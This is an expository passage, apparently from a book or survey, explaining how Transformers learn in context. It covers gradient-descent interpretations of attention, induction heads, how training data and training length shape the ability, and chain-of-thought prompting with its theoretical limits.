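One solution is to train a small model from scratch on data that the researchers control completely. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a Transformer of 9.5 million parameters on no text at all. Each of its prompts was a series of number problems that shared a hidden rule:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

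Each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and the output was their weighted sum. The weights stayed the same within a prompt and changed from one prompt to the next. Twenty demonstrations are just enough to calculate the weights exactly.

Garg and colleagues measured the model's squared error, scaled so that always answering zero would score about 1. On functions the model had never seen, the error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard statistical method and the best possible one here, reaches zero error after 20 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the model's error was also close to that of least squares.

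Memorization cannot explain this result. The model was trained on 32 million sets of weights, but picking the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2, higher than its actual error. In another run, the model was trained on only 10,000 sets, and it did about as well as before, even though the best match would have given an error of about 0.5. Garg and colleagues also trained other Transformers on harder families of functions, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Given 100 demonstrations, the model could learn an unfamiliar tree better than standard tree-fitting algorithms could.

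By any ordinary standard this is learning a new rule from examples, but a defender of the Bayesian account need not disagree. Garg and colleagues drew the weights from a bell curve centred on zero. For weights like these, the Bayesian average over all linear functions gives exactly the same predictions as least squares (in its minimum-norm form, when there are too few examples to determine the weights), so we cannot tell the two descriptions apart from the answers alone.

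The range of training tasks also matters. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that Transformers trained on a narrow range of linear functions could learn only similar functions in context, while those trained on a wide enough range could learn any linear function.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

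Garg and colleagues showed that a Transformer can match a learning algorithm, but they did not show how its layers carry one out. One proposal is that the layers perform gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent.

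The simplest case has one number as input and one as output, with the rule y = w × x. Take N demonstrations and half the average squared error as the loss. One step of gradient descent changes the weight by

Δw = (η/N) × Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If w starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x_q after one step is

Δw × x_q = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ × x_q)

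In an attention layer, each position in the prompt supplies a key and a value, and the current position supplies a query. The layer measures how well the query matches each key and adds up the values, weighting each by its match. If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the outputs yᵢ, the query is x_q, and multiplication measures the match, then the layer computes Σ yᵢ (xᵢ × x_q). Its fixed weights can supply the factor η/N, which gives the same formula.

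For example, say the hidden rule is y = 2x, with demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.2. Gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, so it predicts 1 × 3 = 3. The attention layer computes 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6), which is also 3. The right answer is 6, so more steps are needed. The layer can also subtract its own predictions from the demonstrations' outputs, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer does the same calculation with these errors and adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. A second step of gradient descent gives the same result, although the Transformer's own weights stay fixed throughout.

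Training can find this solution. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on problems with ten-number inputs, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, and its weights matched their construction. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent by learning to correct for the shape of the problem. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of this type cannot do better on such data than one step of gradient descent. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) had also shown how a Transformer could carry out gradient descent. Their design needed several layers in sequence for each step, and von Oswald and colleagues doubted that training would find it. Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025) reports that Akyürek and colleagues also found that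 the outputs of trained models closely matched those of gradient descent and of ridge regression, a variant of least squares that favours small weights.

These results may not extend to a model like GPT-3. The exact equivalence requires linear attention, which omits softmax, the operation real Transformers use to turn matches into positive shares that add up to one. The construction also puts each input and its output in a single token, whereas in text they are usually many tokens apart, although von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that trained models can join them in their early layers. The biggest difference is that these small models were trained only on regression problems from one family, so they could reduce their loss only by learning to do regression. A language model is trained on text, where recognising a familiar pattern is often enough to reduce the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues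 expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

A more general result needs fewer of these simplifications but also proves less. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues show that a prompt can have the same effect as a change of weights. In a Transformer, attention passes its output to an ordinary network layer. Suppose that this layer multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W, and that the prompt causes attention to add a vector a to x. Then

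W(x + a) = (W + ΔW) x, where ΔW = (W a) xᵀ / ‖x‖²

So adding a to the input gives the same output as leaving the input unchanged and adding ΔW to the weights. This identity explains how a model with fixed weights can behave like one with updated weights. But it holds for any a, including one from a misleading or meaningless prompt, so it doesn't show whether the implied update is a good one. ΔW also changes with every new x, unlike the lasting changes that fine-tuning makes.

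### Evidence from inside the networks

Recognition and learning are hard to separate through experiments on inputs and outputs, so some recent work examines the network's internal calculations. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both in the same kind of small model, produced by different mechanisms. They trained two-layer Transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities for moving between them.

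A model can predict such a sequence in two ways. It can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use the table it memorised for that chain, or it can find earlier occurrences of the current state and count what came next. Counting works on any chain but needs a longer sequence than the first method, which fails on unfamiliar chains.

Models trained on few chains used identification, and those trained on many used counting. Gibson and colleagues disabled connections one at a time and traced a separate circuit for each method. In the identifying circuit, early layers build a summary of the whole sequence, and later layers use it to retrieve the right probabilities. In the counting circuit, attention goes directly to the relevant earlier positions. On this evidence, recognition and learning are different processes.

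The internal evidence from large language models so far fits recognition more directly. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3-8B, whose internal state at each position is a list of 4,096 numbers. They ran the model on prompts whose demonstrations all shared a relation and on corrupted versions whose demonstrations did not, then copied part of the internal state from the good run into the corrupted one. Copying a component with about 70 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying everything else restored none. Inserting the component for a different relation shifted the model's answers towards that relation.

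So the model forms something like a compact label for the task. But the relations came from a dataset of facts about the world, which a language model probably already knows. The Bayesian account predicts a label for a known relation, and the experiment does not show whether the model could form one for a relation new to it. Tang and colleagues add that they have not traced the whole circuit.

Niu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but is not an independent symbolic algorithm. Such an algorithm would work the same way whatever symbols it was given.

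### Many demonstrations and a test of generalisation

Recognising a task should not take many examples. In the two-task calculation above, the third demonstration added almost nothing, and Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight. GPT-3's prompts had room for at most about a hundred. Longer context windows have since allowed many-shot prompting, which uses hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. If scores keep rising with that many, the model is probably using the demonstrations for more than identifying the task.

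Performance does seem to keep improving as demonstrations are added. Agarwal et al. (2024) found that additional demonstrations helped on language and other tasks, mostly in experiments with a single model. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested four models with up to 100 demonstrations and found that average accuracy usually peaked between 50 and 100. These results are not conclusive, because a model that only recognizes tasks it already knows might need a long prompt to tell thousands of similar ones apart.

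De Wynter's main aim was to test in-context learning against a formal definition of learning from computational learning theory. Under this definition, a learner that has seen examples from one distribution must, with high probability, keep its error below a fixed limit on examples from any other distribution over the same inputs. For example, someone who has learned to check a path through small mazes should also be able to check one through large mazes.

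The nine tasks used artificial strings and symbols, so that the models could get little help from their knowledge of language. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones had an even number of zeros. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the examples, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%. With the best prompt for each task, the four models averaged 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, 80% for even zeros and 63% for checking a route through a maze. They averaged 61% for deciding whether one string was the reverse of another, which is not far above guessing. The models were right 81% of the time when they checked the final balance of a vending machine, but only 16% of the time when they had to calculate it themselves.

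Some of the results suggest that in-context learning is learning. Replacing the words of the instructions with random ones greatly reduced accuracy when there were few demonstrations but made little difference when there were many, so the models must have been getting the task from the examples. But accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the demonstrations. The average decline was more than three times as steep when the prompt asked for written reasoning as when it contained only examples, though the decline varied a great deal. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one.

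The four models, which include GPT-4o, date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind current ones. De Wynter left out models trained to reason before answering, and expected that they would do better but still be brittle. Older methods, such as decision trees, beat the language models' average on about half of the tasks where de Wynter compared them, but they had a training set of 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100. The older methods also got worse when the test inputs changed, on every task except even zeros, so this weakness can't disqualify in-context learning as learning without also disqualifying much of conventional machine learning.

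## How in-context learning arises during training

Researchers often call in-context learning emergent, but they mean different things by the word. Some mean that developers designed neither the Transformer nor its training objective to produce in-context learning. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in this sense. Others mean that the ability appears suddenly during a single training run. The 2022 definition of emergent abilities instead compares models of different sizes.

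An ability can be emergent in one of these senses and not in the others. Garg and colleagues trained their models only to learn functions from examples, so the ability was not emergent in the sense of arising without being trained for. An ability could also appear suddenly at the same stage of training in models of every size, and a comparison of the finished models would then miss the sudden change. Olsson and colleagues found something close to this when they tracked the loss at later tokens.

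### Induction heads

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Olsson and colleagues argue that much of in-context learning comes from pairs of heads that continue repeated sequences. If token A is followed by token B in a text and A then occurs again, these heads make B more probable as the next token.

Suppose the text so far is A B C D A. A head in an early layer, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token it finds there. Each position then carries its own token and a mark showing its predecessor:

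| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A |
| Mark | none | A | B | C | D |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, its query is the current token, A, and its keys are the marks. The only match is at position 2, just after the earlier A. The value there is B, so the head copies B towards the output and raises B's probability.

This circuit needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head. It works for any tokens A and B, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model cannot have memorised.

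Some induction heads also match text that is similar rather than identical. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that linked corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. They tested another on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines with the same combination of categories.

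### The evidence for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues analysed snapshots of 34 models taken throughout training. At first, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

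The changes in the models' predictions were consistent with copying. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To go beyond coincidence in time, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job of two. They replaced the key at each position j with a blend,

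new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. One-layer models with blended keys did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In another experiment, they removed individual heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

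The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and had only about 15 snapshots of each. They also point out that models may be learning to combine layers more generally in the same period, so other circuits could form alongside induction heads and contribute to in-context learning. The steady 0.4 nats is ambiguous too, because the 50th token becomes easier to predict as training goes on, and keeping the same advantage over it may require new mechanisms. They rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium" and correlational.

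Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score was about the same for models of very different sizes, whereas in the GPT-3 experiments larger models gained more from demonstrations. Induction heads could therefore account for the improvement that all sizes share without explaining why larger models gain more from demonstrations.

Gibson and colleagues offer a theory of why induction heads form suddenly. Each half of the circuit is almost useless without the other, since the information one head writes about the previous token has no effect until another head uses it. In a rough calculation, the loss near the start of training improves only in proportion to β × δ, where δ is the strength of attention to the previous position and β is the strength of the matching. If both are 0.01, the product is 0.0001, so training has hardly any slope to follow.

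A more careful calculation adds a small slope for each strength separately. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov chains, for example, a state is slightly more likely than usual to recur two steps later, so attending to the previous position slightly lowers the loss. Such effects slowly increase both strengths until they reinforce each other, and then the loss drops sharply. When Gibson and colleagues removed the two-step regularity from the end of each sequence, δ grew, as the theory predicted, with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

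### What in the data favours in-context learning

The architecture makes induction heads possible, but a model could also reduce its loss by memorising. Chan and colleagues suspected that the training data determine whether a model develops induction heads or memorises. Words in natural text come in bursts, so a rare name that has appeared once in an article will probably appear again soon. Most words are rare, and many have several meanings.

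To vary these properties separately, Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence had eight labelled images and a ninth for the model to label. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy its label from the context instead.

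Chan and colleagues then tested for each strategy. To measure in-context learning, they showed the model two characters it had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random. To measure memory, they asked for the label of a familiar character that did not appear in the context. Several changes to the data increased in-context learning, usually at the expense of memory:

- A higher proportion of bursty sequences.
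- More characters, from 100 up to 12,800 (with rotated and flipped copies), which made each one rarer.
- Several possible labels per character, with one of them used consistently within a sequence.
- More variation between drawings of the same character.

The last result surprised them, since variation makes the task harder. It seems to hamper memorising more than it hampers copying from context.

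Large language models can both memorise training data and learn from context. Chan and colleagues produced both abilities in one network by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which the xth most common character appears with probability proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 1, the ten most common of 12,800 characters make up about 29% of draws, compared with 0.08% if all are equally common. The model memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this pattern, with α close to 1.

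In-context learning also depended on the architecture. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance on the in-context test, even with the same data and number of parameters as the transformers. The transformers' success on unseen characters is evidence against the view that models only recognise tasks from training, although the labels 0 and 1 had appeared in training. Chan and colleagues did not vary the burstiness of real text, so extending the results from characters to language still rests on analogy.

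Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of different tasks in training. Their tasks were linear functions of eight numbers with some random noise in the outputs. If training contains only M functions, with weights w₁ to w_M, the best possible prediction on the training tasks uses the average

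ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of function i on the demonstrations so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. A function whose total error is 1 larger than another's gets about a seventh as much weight. This is the Bayesian account of in-context learning with a fixed list of concepts, and this method does badly on functions outside the list. Ridge regression is the best method for functions in general.

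With up to about 64 training functions, the Transformer behaved like the average over its list of functions. With more, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new functions than the average would. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Below it, extra training on the same functions pushed the model towards the average. Above it, extra training pushed the model towards ridge regression, and its ability to learn new functions depended on not reaching the lower training loss that the average would have given.

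Larger networks needed more diverse data before they could learn functions outside the list. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training, reduced the diversity needed. A bigger model trained on the same data is therefore not always better at in-context learning.

### Fading with longer training

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments on similar data for 50 million steps and found that in-context learning appeared and then faded. The models gradually came to rely on memorised labels instead, even though every training sequence was bursty and they could have got all the answers right by copying from context. The training loss continued to fall during this change, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed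 it.

Wider networks and those trained on more characters lost in-context learning more slowly, but deeper networks did not reliably do so. A Zipfian distribution with α = 1 delayed both the rise and the fall of the ability, while with α = 2 the ability never appeared. The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which prevented the fading for as long as the experiments lasted but left the models with little or no memory of the labels.

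Singh and colleagues suggest a reason why the model eventually relies on memory rather than context. Attention is rarely perfectly focused, so a head that copies from the context also copies a little from the wrong positions. Even if the answer is always right, its probability stays below 1, and training can still reduce the cross-entropy loss by raising it. They did not test this explanation.

They did not test large language models either. They found the same fading when they replaced the images with token embeddings (lists of numbers that represent tokens) from Meta's Llama models, but the task was still to match items to labels. Natural language has a huge number of rare items, which might explain why nobody had reported the effect in a large language model by 2023.

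### Competition between memorising and in-context strategies

It is puzzling that in-context learning appears at all if memorising is the better strategy in the long run. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues investigated this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), using a two-layer Transformer trained on sequences of two labelled characters and a query. In one test, they swapped the labels of the two characters in the context. The model gave the label shown in the context early in training, but later gave the one it had memorised.

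The later strategy still depended on the context, because the model used its memory to choose among the labels that appeared there. Accuracy reached 98.7% when the correct label was in the context, even beside the wrong character, but was barely better than chance when that label was missing.

Both strategies also used the same heads in the second layer, which copied labels from the context and changed little once they had formed. Singh and colleagues checked this by putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier snapshots of the model, which then behaved almost as they had before. The heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position.

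The memory-based strategy develops slowly, and in-context learning also needs the copying heads that form with it. This helps explain how in-context learning can take over for a time, even though it could not have developed quickly alone. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". In their main experiments, the query was usually a different drawing from its match in the context. When they made the two drawings identical, in-context learning no longer faded.

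Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in their experiments with Markov chains. One was at about 94 training chains, below which the network memorised the chains and never formed an induction head. They attribute this threshold to a race between memorisation and the induction circuit, in which whichever gets ahead receives most of the later training signal. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction circuit takes about the same time to form however many there are. Slowing the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Including each chain's identity in the input, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold.

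The second threshold is at about 7,000 chains and seems to depend on the network's capacity. Between the two thresholds, the network first learned the general method and later memorised the chains, as in the fading that Singh and colleagues observed. Above 7,000, it should keep the general method indefinitely because it cannot memorise that many chains. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, since the loss was still falling slowly when training ended, and a second method gave an estimate of about 5,000.

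A large language model encounters far more tasks in training than these small networks do, but it also has far more room to memorise them. Their thresholds therefore do not show whether its in-context learning would persist if training continued indefinitely.

### Random onset in Pythia models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear in models trained on ordinary text. They used models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. Each size had ten runs with different seeds. A seed is the random number that sets a run's starting weights and, often, the order of its data. Each run had 154 snapshots, most 1,000 steps apart.

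They tested four simple abilities:

- Copying: a string appears once in full and again without its last token, which the model must supply.
- Repetition: the model must complete a word that has already appeared, such as "attention" after "atten".
- Pattern completion: the model must give the next number in a numbered list.
- Indirect object identification: a sentence mentions Mary and John, John gives something away, and the model must name Mary as the recipient.

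Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present once the correct token was the model's most probable next token. On the copying prompt, all ten models at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, succeeded by the end of training, while some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size varied a great deal in when they first succeeded, but larger models succeeded earlier on average. The other three tasks showed the same trend.

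An ability that appears suddenly during training can also seem to appear suddenly as model size increases. If every model trains for the same number of steps and smaller ones tend to acquire the ability later, training will end before some of the smaller ones acquire it. A comparison of finished models may then show the ability only in the larger ones, even though smaller models that do acquire it do so in the same way.

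Within a training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring snapshots. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues ran the later snapshot on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then ran the earlier snapshot on the same prompt, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the recorded one. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, then replaced the patterns of up to 16 heads together.

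Patching in the later snapshot's attention patterns recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier snapshot could do the task before it would have learned to by itself. The effect was spread over several heads. For copying, these included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, much like the two heads of an induction circuit. Evidently, the rest of the earlier network could already use these patterns, but the network could not yet produce them. The experiment tells us less about why it couldn't, because the patterns were taken from the later snapshot.

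Baherwani and colleagues looked for the reason in artificial tasks where the right attention pattern is known. In one, the model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 output bits, each determined by whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps. One step they examined closely came when two attention heads together picked out the right input bits for one output bit. When they added a bonus to the attention scores of the right bits, the model learned almost at once.

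In a second task, the model had to apply a local rule to a row of cells, and longer rows took longer to learn. With 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the attention bonus the flat period lasted only about 100 steps. Adding heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues think that each head searches for a pattern separately, so having more heads makes finding it more likely. That would fit the earlier onset in larger Pythia models, though the team did not vary the number of heads in Pythia.

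The main Pythia results depend on a single prompt per task. Baherwani and colleagues did this because onset times differ between prompts for the same task, so an average over many prompts would probably rise more gradually than the curve for one. In a check on several copying prompts, the prompts shared an average of 23% of their important heads, compared with 5% expected by chance. The check included only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter models because the other three could not copy every string, although all ten had passed the original test.

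The changes described as "abrupt" could also be gradual on a finer scale, because the snapshots are 1,000 steps apart. At about 2 million tokens per step, that gap is about 2 billion tokens, nearly as long as the whole period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Baherwani and colleagues also leave open whether their findings apply to models with more than a billion parameters, or to abilities more complex than copying a string.

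## Chain-of-thought prompting

The demonstrations in earlier experiments paired an input with its answer. That format worked poorly on problems that take several steps. With it, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved only 18% of the word problems in GSM8K. Chain-of-thought prompting adds a worked solution between the input and the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the method its name, and defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in natural language, that lead to the final answer. (Jason Wei led this work. Jerry Wei led the 2023 study of reversed labels.)

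### One problem, two prompts

In their paper's opening example, the demonstration question is about Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. The new question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys six more. The two prompts differ only in the answer given to the demonstration question. The wording below is slightly shortened.

| | Ordinary few-shot prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
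|---|---|---|
| Answer shown for the tennis balls | The answer is 11. | Two cans of 3 balls make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| What the model writes for the apples | The answer is 27. | 23 − 20 = 3 apples left. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

This is still in-context learning, and the model continues the pattern of the demonstration by writing steps of its own.

Shortly before the chain-of-thought paper appeared, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad", mostly by fine-tuning them. To teach addition, they trained models on 100,000 sums with the working written out in a fixed notation. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad shows that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 carried, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. Chain-of-thought prompting uses a few worked solutions in everyday language instead of a training set, and the same prompt can serve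 many kinds of problem.

The boundary between scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting is not sharp, because Nye and colleagues also tried scratchpads in few-shot prompts. With four demonstrations, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly using a scratchpad and 8.8% without one. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats the scratchpad as a managed workspace and the chain as a mere sequence. But a Transformer can attend to any earlier token in either case, so the two differ only in how neatly the text is organized.

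### Results on word problems

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models. They wrote eight demonstrations by hand and used them for four of their five sets of word problems, including GSM8K. For each question, they generated one chain of thought by always taking the most probable next token. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary few-shot | Chain of thought |
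|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| text-curie-001 (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion (presumed) | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 175 billion (presumed) | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

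The best earlier result was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 combined with a second model that judged its solutions. PaLM exceeded that with eight examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

Chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly on problems with several steps. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, it raised the largest PaLM model's score from 42.2% to 94.7%. On problems that need a single operation, the model scored 94.1% with or without it.

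Every model with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting than without it. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and many never arrived at an answer that the scoring software could read. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method improves performance only in models of around 100 billion parameters.

They also read 50 chains of thought in which the largest LaMDA reached the right answer, and found faulty reasoning in only one or two. Of 50 with a wrong answer, 46% were nearly right, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

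### What the chain contributes

Chain-of-thought prompting might help for reasons other than the reasoning itself, so Wei and colleagues tested three variants. The first replaced the chain of thought with only an equation. The second replaced it with a row of dots, one for each character of that equation, to give the model extra computation without content. The third put the reasoning after the answer, which should work just as well if demonstrations with reasoning only help the model access relevant knowledge.

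The table gives LaMDA's scores at 137 billion parameters. MAWPS is a collection of easier word problems. In the last-letter task, the model must join the final letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn".

| Prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary few-shot | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 50.1 | Not tested |
| Dots | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
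| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 |
| Full chain of thought | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 |

Asking for an equation helped on easier problems, where the equation follows directly from the question. But in one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping pong game and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which mixes minutes with points, and gave the answer as 6, although the expression equals 9, which happens to be correct. With a chain of thought, it first found that 25% more than 4 is 5 and then added the two scores.

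Replacing the reasoning steps with dots or putting them after the answer gave almost no benefit on any of the three tasks. The steps evidently help only when they have content and come before the answer.

The exact wording of the demonstrations mattered less than one might expect. When two other authors wrote their own chains for the same eight problems, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K. But on a task about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who had written the chains. In preliminary tests, two authors failed to write any chain that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

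### "Let's think step by step"

Chain-of-thought prompting does not require demonstrations. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it write its reasoning. They then gave the model the question and that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to obtain a number.

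Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt without demonstrations raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith. Eight demonstrations with worked reasoning raised it further, to 48.7% and 93.0%. With eight demonstrations that gave only answers, accuracy was just 15.6% and 33.8%. The largest PaLM model improved on GSM8K by a similar amount with the step-by-step prompt, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

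Only phrases that encouraged reasoning gave a clear improvement. On MultiArith, accuracy was 57.5% with "Let's think", 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!".

Demonstrations from a different task were less useful than the instruction alone. With chains that answered multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy on MultiArith reached only 27.0%. The same chains helped more on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, which suggests that demonstrations help partly by showing the model what form the answer should take.

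One of the apparent gains came from the way Kojima and colleagues extracted answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require linking several facts, the step-by-step instruction seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when they asked for the answer with a plain "The answer is", accuracy was 54.3% without the instruction and 52.3% with it. The GSM8K result hardly changed with the wording. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the instruction lowered accuracy with either wording.

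These results fit the idea that the model already had the ability to write worked solutions and needed only a cue. They do not show where the ability came from. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions using data it has not published, though Kojima and colleagues saw similar jumps in the original GPT-3.

### More serial computation

A Transformer processes each token through a fixed number of consecutive layers, 96 in GPT-3. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than this will not fit into one forward pass unless the network can find a shortcut that does many of them in parallel. Writing out an intermediate result avoids the limit, because the model reads the result back in at the bottom layer and can use all 96 layers for the next part of the calculation.

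Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles is a problem of this kind. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every shuffle, each step is easy. If it answers all at once, it must combine every shuffle in a fixed number of stages, which complexity theorists believe is impossible when the series can be arbitrarily long.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much expressive power a chain of thought adds to a transformer, depending on how the chain's length grows with input length.

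| Length of the chain | What the Transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the class TC⁰, problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| Proportional to log n | At most the class L, problems that need only about log n of memory |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, problems solvable in polynomial time |

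The results rest on two inclusions. For a chain of t(n) tokens,

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems a Transformer can solve with that many written tokens. On the left, whatever a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) can do in t(n) steps, some Transformer can do with a chain of about that length. On the right, whatever the Transformer can do, a computer can do with memory proportional to t(n) + log n. A very short chain therefore adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem on which a logarithmic one would help.

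*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result by having a transformer simulate a circuit one gate at a time. For example, suppose a circuit computes "not x₁, and x₂" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The model first writes 1, the output of the NOT gate. It then writes the output of the AND gate, which combines that 1 with x₂ and gives 1. At each step, attention retrieves the values the gate needs, the following network layer computes the gate, and the model writes the result as a token. A circuit with T gates therefore takes about T tokens, however deep the circuit is.

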